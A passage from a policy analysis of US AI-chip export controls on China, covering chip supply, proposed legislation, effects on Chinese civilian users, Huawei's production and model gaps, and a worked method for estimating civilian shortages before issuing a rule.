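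Extra chips help buyers outside China only if they have somewhere to install them. Nvidia lists land, power, buildings and capital among the limits on its customers, alongside its own "supply constraints". A cloud company waiting for an electricity connection would not get its servers running any sooner if Nvidia stopped selling to China.

Supply also grows over time. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and capacity rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October, mainly because of multiyear memory agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Only $69 billion of that is due by the end of January 2027. The emphasis on memory suggests that Nvidia expects it to stay scarce. Revenue from China could help pay for more capacity, so over several years Chinese orders might add to supply as well as draw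 on it. But new memory factories take years to build, so buyers waiting now would see little of that benefit.

### Would a ban shorten the queue?

The best available evidence is from 2025, when Nvidia sold almost no accelerators lawfully to China after April. That November, in *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia told investors that "the clouds are sold out" and that customers were fully using even its older chips. Buyers elsewhere were still waiting for chips after Nvidia lost the Chinese market. The loss may have shortened their wait, but nobody can tell by how much, because Nvidia does not publish waiting times.

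Nvidia's sales to China probably had only a small effect on supply to other buyers. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China, equal to about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. If it had used the same inputs for American and allied customers, it could have filled about 2 percent more of their orders, or somewhat more if memory was the limiting input.

The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would matter much more. They contain enough HBM for 450,000 B200s. Republic World reports that Beijing is withholding approval, and in the meantime nobody is using the chips. If the 600,000 figure is right, other buyers have lost a great deal of supply, with little gain for Chinese buyers.

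Nvidia has made conflicting statements about whether its foreign sales leave fewer chips for other customers. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying in September 2025 that these sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on rented computing power could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's Colette Kress replied that the rule would not affect revenue because the company had a backlog of demand for chips such as Vera Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If other customers will buy every chip that the rule keeps from the affected data centres, those data centres were taking chips that other customers wanted.

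The largest cloud and internet companies would probably get much of any freed supply, because they sign contracts years ahead and can take thousands of servers at once. They accounted for 56 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Start-ups and universities would not necessarily get more chips, and a university would benefit mainly if the cloud companies then charged less for computing time. Buyers in allied countries have no priority, since the conditions in the H200 rule protect only customers in the United States.

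### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025 the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed. Its stated aim was to let American small businesses, start-ups and universities buy advanced chips before foreign customers. According to Tom's Hardware, an exporter would have had to certify that:

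- American customers had the right to decline the chips first.
- No American orders were waiting.
- The export would not delay American customers' orders or reduce the manufacturing capacity available to them.
- The foreign buyer was not getting a better price or better terms.
- The foreign buyer would not use the chips to undercut American competitors abroad.

The government would have had to refuse the licence if any certificate was missing, and would have refused the most powerful chips regardless. The bill covered any chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more. The H20 falls just below that, but the bill would have covered it under a separate test of memory speed.

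Accounts differ on which foreign buyers would have had to wait behind American customers. Tom's Hardware describes a rule for all exports, including those to Europe and the United Kingdom, while Eastland describes one for sales to China. A British cloud company would have waited behind every American customer under the first version, but under the second it might have got chips sooner, along with the Americans.

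Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that because chips were scarce, every chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use. This is roughly true in the short run when the exported chip shares a scarce input with the chips Americans want, but it is wrong for finished stock that Americans do not want, such as Nvidia's unsold H20s. Large American buyers stood to gain from the bill, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft supported it.

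Nvidia called the bill unnecessary, compared it to the AI Diffusion Rule, and said that its worldwide sales expanded the market for American companies. The bill's harshest condition was the one on waiting orders. While demand exceeds supply, some American order is always waiting, so this condition would have effectively banned exports of the chips it covered. An American company could also have blocked a foreign rival's delivery by placing an order it did not urgently need. Although the bill named start-ups and universities, none of its five conditions reserved chips for them, and a large cloud company could have used its right to buy first just as easily.

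Nvidia led the lobbying against the bill, with support from the White House, and negotiators took it out of the defence bill at the end of 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security revived part of the idea in the supply conditions of its January 2026 rule on the H200, but left out the right to buy first and the conditions on price and foreign competition. Under that rule, a waiting list blocks a sale only if the sale would make the list longer.

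The dispute came up again on 3 December 2026, when Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he did not remember that and did not know the bill's details.

Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would replace the queue with a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia and AMD asked the Trump administration in September to have the act removed from this year's defence bill, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They argued that overly broad restrictions would speed up China's work on its own chips. Eastland reports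 that congressional leaders have now cleared the act for inclusion in the defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

The ban would free few chips for other buyers at first, because the government already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. It would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy, as it did with the H200.

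## Effects on civilian users in China

Chinese companies, universities and hospitals have struggled to get computing power since 2022, but nobody counts the projects they gave up. Evidence from prices, purchasing records and companies that rationed their services clearly shows a shortage. It doesn't show how much of the shortage the American controls caused, because demand for AI also grew very quickly and Beijing itself kept out some foreign chips.

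### Rationed services and high prices

Chinese AI companies were already rationing their services in June 2024, according to Fortune (2024). By April 2026 the shortage of computing power was severe. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes model developers and cloud companies limiting access and raising prices. The details below come from an AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes with the article, so they may contain errors.

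- Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20 percent of the previous level in January, raised prices in February and March, and refunded customers in April.
- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package, and the premium one often sold out.
- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips.

Programmers and small software firms probably lost the most, because AI agents that write code use tens or hundreds of times as much computing power per task as a chatbot. People who only chat with an AI lost less. DeepSeek's and Tencent's chatbots are still free, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

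Some rationing would have happened even without the controls. TSMC could not meet worldwide demand for advanced chips, and the American developer Anthropic also restricted heavy use of its coding subscription that April.

The gap between prices in China and elsewhere is better evidence of the controls' effect, because a worldwide shortage raises prices everywhere. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported in April 2026 that servers with Nvidia's B300 had doubled in price to nearly $1 million after a crackdown on smuggling. By October they cost about $2.8 million in China and about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The controls and their enforcement explain most of that difference. But these are black-market prices that the most determined buyers will pay for a chip that American law bars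 from China, so they don't show what a typical hospital pays.

Rents for AI chips have sometimes fallen under the controls. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, more than two years after the controls took effect, that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s in China had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, and that many new data centres stood idle. Investors had built many centres in the wrong places or for the wrong kind of work.

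That problem persists. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai computing company, says that surplus and shortage coexist. Training needs large clusters, while much of the demand for running models is for small ones, and places with cheap electricity lack customers. The controls probably make this worse, since buyers have had to assemble data centres from H20s, gaming cards and several Chinese chips that need different software. In November 2026, the market-data firm SMM launched an index of rental prices that should eventually show how rents for each type of chip change.

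### Universities and hospitals

No published survey appears to measure how much computing power Chinese universities and hospitals wanted but could not get. The closest substitute is *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), for which C4ADS, the non-profit that traced chips through Southeast Asia, searched government procurement contracts. It found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 per chip.

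The contracts and tenders describe mostly ordinary purposes. A hospital AI platform at Peking University's health science centre bought Nvidia networking equipment and a Huawei server. A state telecoms institute bought four A100s for a communications management system. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, which is very little for a country with thousands of universities. C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Procurement records also leave out institutions that gave up or bought something weaker, so they are better evidence of how universities get restricted chips than of how many go without.

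Some researchers have looked for substitutes for restricted chips. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested whether discarded mining cards could run AI models and ease shortages that it attributes to the controls. The card tested, the CMP 170HX, uses the A100's processor with much of its capacity disabled.

Universities outside China are short of chips too. In a 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions in several countries, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues found that about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. A Chinese laboratory without H100s might therefore have lacked them even without export controls.

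### Large companies and small ones

Large Chinese companies can stockpile chips, rent them abroad or design their own, with varying success. Alibaba makes its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad than Tencent, whose investment fell in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Tencent has since agreed to lease 100,000 accelerators from Oracle in Southeast Asia, Tom's Hardware reports. That is far above the limit in the November 2026 rule, so Tencent's access may now depend on a licence.

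Smaller companies have less bargaining power. One source said that the developer Moonshot was asked to pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because data centres and their lenders fear a ban. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia has also told its cloud partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. Like the limit in the November rule, such a quota favours large Chinese customers over small ones.

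Start-ups also have to wait behind much larger buyers for chips that comply with the export rules. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, about half of them for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia may make fewer than 3 million in 2027, and some distributors expect to receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for.

Chinese companies are limited by money as well as by chips. Rhodium Group estimates that China's investment in AI is 15 to 20 percent of the American level. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but negative 16 billion in the first half of 2026. They could not have matched American spending even if Washington had allowed every sale, although high chip prices also use up their money faster.

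Efficient models have offset part of the shortage. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that the controls raised the cost of developing AI in China, and that developers adapted by using chips that complied with the rules and models that needed less computing. The resulting models are cheap to use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Small businesses benefit from the low prices when the service is available, but a price war accounts for some of them, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030.

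### Whether civilian and military use can be separated

The argument for broad controls starts from the fact that commercial laboratories build China's best models and the army uses their work. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on the army's procurement documents and concludes that slowing the commercial laboratories also slows the army. It links its analysis to a wider study of thousands of requests for proposals that the army published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the army wanted to buy, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the products worked.

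Jensen Huang took the opposite view in July 2025, saying that China's army would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. That may be true, but the army could still use models that private companies trained on Nvidia chips.

Critics of broad controls reply that most of the computing power serves online shops, search engines, games and office software. Orders for the RTX Pro 5500 support this claim, since three internet companies placed about half of them. The critics argue that a broad control therefore deprives civilians of far more computing power than it denies the army. Supporters answer that the army's share of the chips is the wrong measure, because copying a finished model takes almost no effort. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights stored in one byte each. The army could therefore run a very capable model on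 a single server, which no export control can reliably keep out of China.

A broad control can delay the next model but cannot take away the ones that Chinese laboratories have already published. Foreign models are also available. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's openly published Llama model. The military benefit is therefore a delay, probably of months, and supporters have to argue that those months justify the burden on everyone else.

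Others propose narrower controls that would block only military users and let civilian companies buy chips. The January 2026 rule on H200s partly does this through its customer checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains the main difficulty, which is that export controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale, detect chips passing through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power elsewhere. The controls don't provide these abilities.

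A civilian label on a contract is weak evidence that the end use is civilian. C4ADS notes that Shanghai Maritime University has supplied a ship design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. Minzu University, which mainly educates ethnic minorities, bought a facial recognition server for "smart classrooms", and Chinese authorities have used facial recognition to monitor minorities. Foreign inspectors could look into such cases only with Beijing's permission, which it has little reason to give.

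Smugglers exploit the same lack of checks, which weakens the broad control too. But officials can verify where a chip is much more easily than what it is being used for, as a narrow control would require. This is the best practical argument for a broad rule.

The military argument for the controls is strongest for a laboratory with thousands of accelerators, because only such a laboratory can train a model that the army could not get elsewhere. A hospital that uses eight chips to read scans adds almost nothing to China's military AI, even if its university has defence contracts. The remaining reason to refuse the hospital is that, if small buyers were exempt, someone could evade the controls by combining many small orders.

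### Huawei's chips and the domestic supply

Chinese buyers are turning to domestic chips. The market research firm IDC estimated that Chinese brands supplied about 30 percent of the accelerators sold in China in 2024 and about 35 percent in the first half of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which Chinese companies expected Nvidia's share to shrink further. The Chinese government plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on data centres for uses such as healthcare and city management, and wants at least 80 percent of the core technology to be Chinese. Many hospitals and cities will therefore use Chinese chips regardless of which chips the US allows to be exported.

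Supply has not kept up with demand. Tom's Hardware gives expected output for 2026 as 1.6 million chips from Huawei, about 1 million from Alibaba and Baidu, and 300,000 from Cambricon. It puts total supply at up to 3.5 million, against demand of far more than 5 million. DeepSeek's founder reportedly expected only about 750,000 accelerators from Huawei. The two Huawei figures would roughly agree if the larger one counts dies, because each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, contains two.

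Counting chips also hides differences in quality. The table uses Huawei's published specifications, including the plans it announced in September 2025, to calculate TPP.

| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,800 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 9,600 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 (planned) | 32,000 | 14,400 |
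| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

If Huawei keeps to its plan, it will have a chip that matches the H200's arithmetic speed more than three years after Nvidia began selling the H200. Huawei's chip would have twice the memory speed. Its 2028 chip would still be slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's B300. Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity and more of its scarce chips.

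By TPP, 750,000 Ascend 910Cs equal about 178,000 B300s. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for Nvidia. On that estimate, Huawei would make 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, which supplies the world market.

Nvidia H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If there are 600,000 of them, they have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 750,000 Ascend 910Cs. By holding back the H200s, Beijing may be denying its own companies as much computing power as Huawei will make all year.

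#### Memory and yield

Huawei needs both dies and HBM, and it has drawn on stocks of each. According to Wccftech, most Ascend 910Cs contain dies that TSMC made before it discovered where they were going. As those run out, production depends on SMIC, whose 7-nanometre yield and capacity are in doubt.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the tighter limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which would be enough for only 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at eight stacks each. Huawei has since designed its own memory for the Ascend 950 series but has not published production figures. Fortune also expects the worldwide memory shortage to limit the growth of Chinese chip companies such as SMIC.

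Software limits demand for Huawei's chips, even though they are in short supply. The 910C is better in most respects than the Nvidia cards that Chinese companies may still buy, but many companies prefer Nvidia because their programs use its CUDA software. According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950s, with a target of 2027. If that works, other developers will have more reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips.

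#### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters disagree more about how large China's chip shortage will be than about whether it will continue. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese demand could more than double in 2027. Rhodium Group forecasts that AI investment will rise from 932 billion yuan in 2026 to more than 1.2 trillion in 2027.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) forecasts that 3 million imported H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, because those chips would equal about 880,000 B300s by total processing performance, at least five times the Hudson Institute's estimate for Huawei in 2026. CFR also says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei's output below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to believe, because a hundredfold increase on even the Hudson Institute's lowest figure would nearly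 equal Nvidia's whole output for 2026.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The United States aimed to keep a large lead in AI, so the usual measure of the controls' success is the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Testers generally express this gap as the number of months since an American model of similar ability came out.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran nine tests, two of them not public, in five fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI and AISI sometimes compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese.

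| Comparison | Tester | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking tasks only, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |

In the newest estimate, from late November, Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed blames export controls, chip technology that is still maturing and a crackdown on training models with other models' answers.

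The gap looks small on other measures. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 percent on the LiveBench test, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The gap had been 15 percent early in the year.

The gap between good models' percentage scores shrinks when a test is too easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on a mathematics test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a private programming test, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 13 times DeepSeek V4's. If GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 would solve it about 7 percent of the time.

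CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it has an interest in the result, although it chose its tests before it saw the scores. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. The measured gap also depends on how models are compared. Developers release models months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that comparing it with the next stronger American model gives a different gap from comparing it with the next weaker one. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line for each country.

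The reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows the danger of judging China's progress by one release. The model beat the best American models at designing web pages when it came out in July, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) a day later. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index that month but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It also trailed the leading American models at hacking, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack compared with their 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

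### Why a narrow gap does not show that the controls failed

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that chip controls give no lasting advantage because Chinese firms got around them by stockpiling, renting and innovating. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But a company that has lost its foreign suppliers has to do more research just to replace them, so higher spending and more patents are weak evidence that it can make as many good chips as before.

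The model gap is also weak evidence that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large it would be without them. Chinese developers might have caught up with or overtaken American ones. They also trained many of their models on chips that the controls did not stop. DeepSeek used H800s that it bought lawfully, and other developers rented chips abroad. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, but this is unconfirmed. If he is right, the gap is narrow more because enforcement is weak than because Chinese developers don't need the chips.

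Chinese developers may also have gained some of their models' abilities by copying American models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused them of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently, so a developer can stay close behind the leader without being able to overtake it.

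A country can train a few excellent models with a small share of the world's chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough accelerators to match training runs of about 100,000 chips, and does not need as many in total as the United States. But serving those models to hundreds of millions of people takes many more chips. Chinese users have felt the controls mainly through rationed subscriptions and high prices, which tests of the best model do not measure.

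None of this proves that the controls worked. American developers led before October 2022 and have since had several times as much money as Chinese ones. BIS's most frequently stated aim is to slow China's armed forces, and there is almost no public evidence on whether the controls have done so. The army's procurement documents show that it uses commercial models, but not whether it would use better ones if Chinese laboratories had more chips.

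The next two years should give better evidence of whether the controls work. CSIS expects that training one leading model will take millions of accelerators by 2030 if present trends continue, far more than China can now make or import. If the controls work as their supporters say, the gap should widen as training runs outgrow China's supply. If it stays at about seven months while Chinese developers train on Huawei's chips, the case for burdening civilians in China will be much weaker.

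## Estimating and limiting civilian harm before a rule is issued

The estimate that BIS published with the Affiliates Rule counted licence applications and appeals, so it did not show that carmakers might run out of diodes. Officials could have roughly estimated that risk from five facts about the diodes. An agency can collect most of these facts without revealing which control it is considering.

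### Five questions about the good

1. Which civilian products use it, and how many units does each product need? A control unit with one diode missing is as useless as one with no processor, so the list has to include products that need only a few cents' worth.
2. What share of the supply could the control cut off? Officials should measure this at the narrowest step in production, which for Nexperia was packaging at its Dongguan plant. They should also count lawful sales that cautious suppliers are likely to stop.
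3. How much do manufacturers and distributors hold in stock?
4. How long would buyers take to approve a substitute, and does its maker have spare capacity?
5. What could the target country withhold in return?

The answers go into a short calculation:

Shortfall = (share of supply lost × weekly use × weeks to approve a substitute) − stocks

Retaliation that hits the same good adds to the share lost. Retaliation against a different good needs its own calculation.

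Governments can find out how many chips companies have in stock by asking them. In September 2021, during a chip shortage, the Commerce Department surveyed companies about their stocks, and more than 150 replied. The median chip user's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. The origin of chips is harder to establish. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2024 that half of American companies did not know where their chips came from.

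### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Carmakers use 1,000,000 of a small part each week, ten in each car, so they build 100,000 cars a week. A control removes 40 percent of the supply, or 400,000 parts a week. Stocks cover four weeks of that loss, which makes 1.6 million parts, and carmakers need 16 weeks to approve a substitute. They are short of parts for the other 12 weeks:

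0.4 × 1,000,000 × 12 = 4.8 million parts, or 480,000 cars

At 5 cents each, the 4.8 million missing parts cost $240,000. If the 480,000 cars that can't be sold without them are priced at $30,000 each, the lost sales come to $14.4 billion, or 60,000 times the cost of the parts. An official who ranked goods by trade value would probably never look at this part.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were, including the 1.6 million parts in stock.

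| Change | Parts missing | Cars not built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 million | 480,000 |
| Control removes 20% of supply | 1.6 million | 160,000 |
| No stocks | 6.4 million | 640,000 |
| Target retaliates and removes another 20% | 8.0 million | 800,000 |
| Substitute takes 26 weeks | 8.8 million | 880,000 |

Halving the share of supply lost reduces the number of cars that go unbuilt by two-thirds, because the same stocks last twice as long. Each extra week of approval time adds 40,000 to that number, and with a four-week approval there would be no shortage.

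The calculation assumes that the remaining 60 percent of parts fit any car. If every car needs some parts that only the affected supplier makes, all production stops when stocks run out, and the loss is 1.2 million cars. The real figure depends on how many car designs rely on a single supplier, which only the carmakers and their electronics suppliers know.

The estimate also treats stocks as a common pool, but a carmaker with no stock would lose output in the first week while a rival with plenty carried on. Buyers may order extra parts as soon as they hear of the control, which makes the shortage start sooner, and the substitute's maker may not be able to supply 400,000 parts a week. Other omissions make the estimate too high, because carmakers can use overtime later to build some of the missing cars, pay brokers for scarce parts, or approve a substitute faster in an emergency. Officials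 can use the result to judge whether to expect thousands of missing cars or hundreds of thousands, but not to predict the exact number.

### What BIS does in practice

US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them before the final version takes effect. The US Code exempts export controls from those steps. Because BIS does not have to propose its rules first, it is also exempt from the Regulatory Flexibility Act's requirement to study a rule's effects on small businesses. It stated in both the Affiliates Rule and the January 2026 rule on H200s that it had not done such a study.

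Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, the government should restrict exports only after fully considering the effects on the American economy. This standard does not cover buyers in other countries, and neither the Affiliates Rule nor the H200 rule includes such an assessment.

Both rules do include an estimate of the time companies will spend on forms. For the H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work. But the same document gives 29.7 minutes per application, so 100 applications would take 49.5 hours. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips under the policy in one quarter.

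BIS must also state whether a rule is "significant" under a 1993 executive order, because the White House budget office reviews significant rules. One test is whether the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. BIS called the H200 rule significant but not the Affiliates Rule, according to the Federal Register (2025). Yet Applied Materials and Lam Research each expected the Affiliates Rule to reduce its sales by about $600 million. Lost sales aren't the same as a loss to the economy, but it seems very unlikely that the rule's effect was below $100 million a year.

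#### Comments after the fact

BIS usually asks for comments after a rule takes effect. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* is dated 14 March 2025, eight weeks after the foundry rule it discusses took effect. The National Law Review gives 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline for the November 2026 rule. By then, suppliers to Malaysia and the other four countries will have needed licences for two months.

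Public comments have changed export control rules, though slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote parts of its October 2022 controls a year later in response to comments, and says it issued the January 2025 foundry rule "in response to requests from the public". But it suspended the Affiliates Rule without considering the 29 comments it had received, according to the Federal Register. When BIS extended the suspension in November 2026, it again deferred considering them to "future, subsequent rulemakings". If the rule returns on 10 January, it will be the version BIS wrote before anyone could comment.

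Congress expected more of BIS under the previous export control law. When a rule took effect immediately, Congress wanted BIS to reissue it "after public comments have been fully considered" (U.S. Code, 2000).

Officials can estimate a control's effects without announcing it. This matters because the best argument for skipping consultation is that it gives the target time to stock up. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected the controls that BIS announced that December. Officials could survey stocks and approval times for widely used parts every year, whatever rules they are planning, and estimate the shortage in private. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, the president must notify committees of Congress before amending the regulations, and the estimate could go with that notice in confidence.

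### Practice in Japan, the Netherlands and the EU

Governments can consult on chip controls before issuing them, as Japan did in 2023. Japan published its draft list of chipmaking equipment on 31 March, took comments for about a month, issued the final version on 23 May and applied it from 23 July. Chinese factories therefore had almost four months to place orders. Tokyo Electron's sales to China rose sharply that year, but they stayed high after the controls began, so the advance notice cannot have caused all of the increase.

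The Dutch government gave about two months' notice of its 2023 licence requirement for immersion machines and one day's notice when it widened the requirement in September 2024. It relied on a clause in the EU's dual-use regulation that lets a member state control extra goods for reasons of public security. The European Commission's 2016 impact assessment for that regulation covered the export control system as a whole. The Dutch government does not appear to have published an estimate of what its controls on chipmaking machines would cost the people who buy the chips.

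### Remedies

Officials who foresee a shortage can still issue the rule and reduce the harm. The table shows how six remedies would work in the invented example, in which 480,000 cars go unbuilt without any of them. The size of each remedy is arbitrary, so the table can't be used to rank them.

| Remedy | Invented assumption | Cars not built |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-in period | Supply continues for 8 weeks while buyers approve a substitute | 160,000 |
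| General licence | Half of the lost supply may continue | 160,000 |
| Small-quantity exception | Carmakers that use 5% of the parts are exempt | 456,000 |
| Allied coordination | Approved factories in allied countries add 100,000 parts a week | 320,000 |
| Stockpiles | Stocks are twice as large | 320,000 |
| Review date | Officials lift the control after 8 weeks | 160,000 |

#### Phase-in periods and general licences

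A phase-in protects buyers only if it lasts about as long as they need to approve a substitute. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) delayed compliance with some of its new controls until 31 December, four weeks after they took effect, according to Holland & Knight (2024). That is long enough to complete deliveries but too short to test and approve a new part. The AI Diffusion Rule delayed compliance by 120 days for most provisions and 365 days for a few, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025). The government dropped the rule two days before the 120 days ended, so its caps never applied to any buyer.

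The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may need a phase-in period as much as companies do. In April 2026 it moved a deadline for chip designers from 13 April to 31 December, partly to give itself more time to process their applications (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). Six weeks before the new date, the November rule made designers in Israel and some other countries ineligible for "authorized" status with immediate effect, and companies can't plan around a phase-in that the agency may end early.

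The obvious way to abuse a phase-in period is to stockpile. Officials can limit this by capping each buyer's purchases during the period at its usual volume, but they need reliable records of past orders to do so.

A general licence lets a class of transactions continue without individual applications. In October 2023 BIS issued a temporary one to give toolmakers in the United States and allied countries time to find suppliers outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Mondaq's *Comment Period For BIS Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Items Export Controls Rules*. BIS uses these licences regularly. Its December 2024 package revised two of them and created two licence exceptions, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). One exception covers less advanced Chinese factories, and Squire Patton Boggs'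 *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says it lets American companies keep serving markets for older technology.

A general licence helps more if it covers the step where supply could fail. The temporary licence in the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia's European factories but not its plant in Dongguan, and BIS expected it to save only ten applications in its first year. It was also open to abuse. Outside the close partner countries, it covered a listed company's affiliate if the affiliate was a joint venture with an American or allied firm, but its text set no minimum stake for that firm. A listed company could have given a friendly partner a 1 percent stake in an affiliate and kept buying through it. The licence lasted about two months, which limited both this risk and the benefit to honest buyers.

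#### Small orders

In the example, an exception for small orders barely changes the total, but the carmakers it covers lose nothing. These buyers are often the least able to pay for lawyers or wait for a licence.

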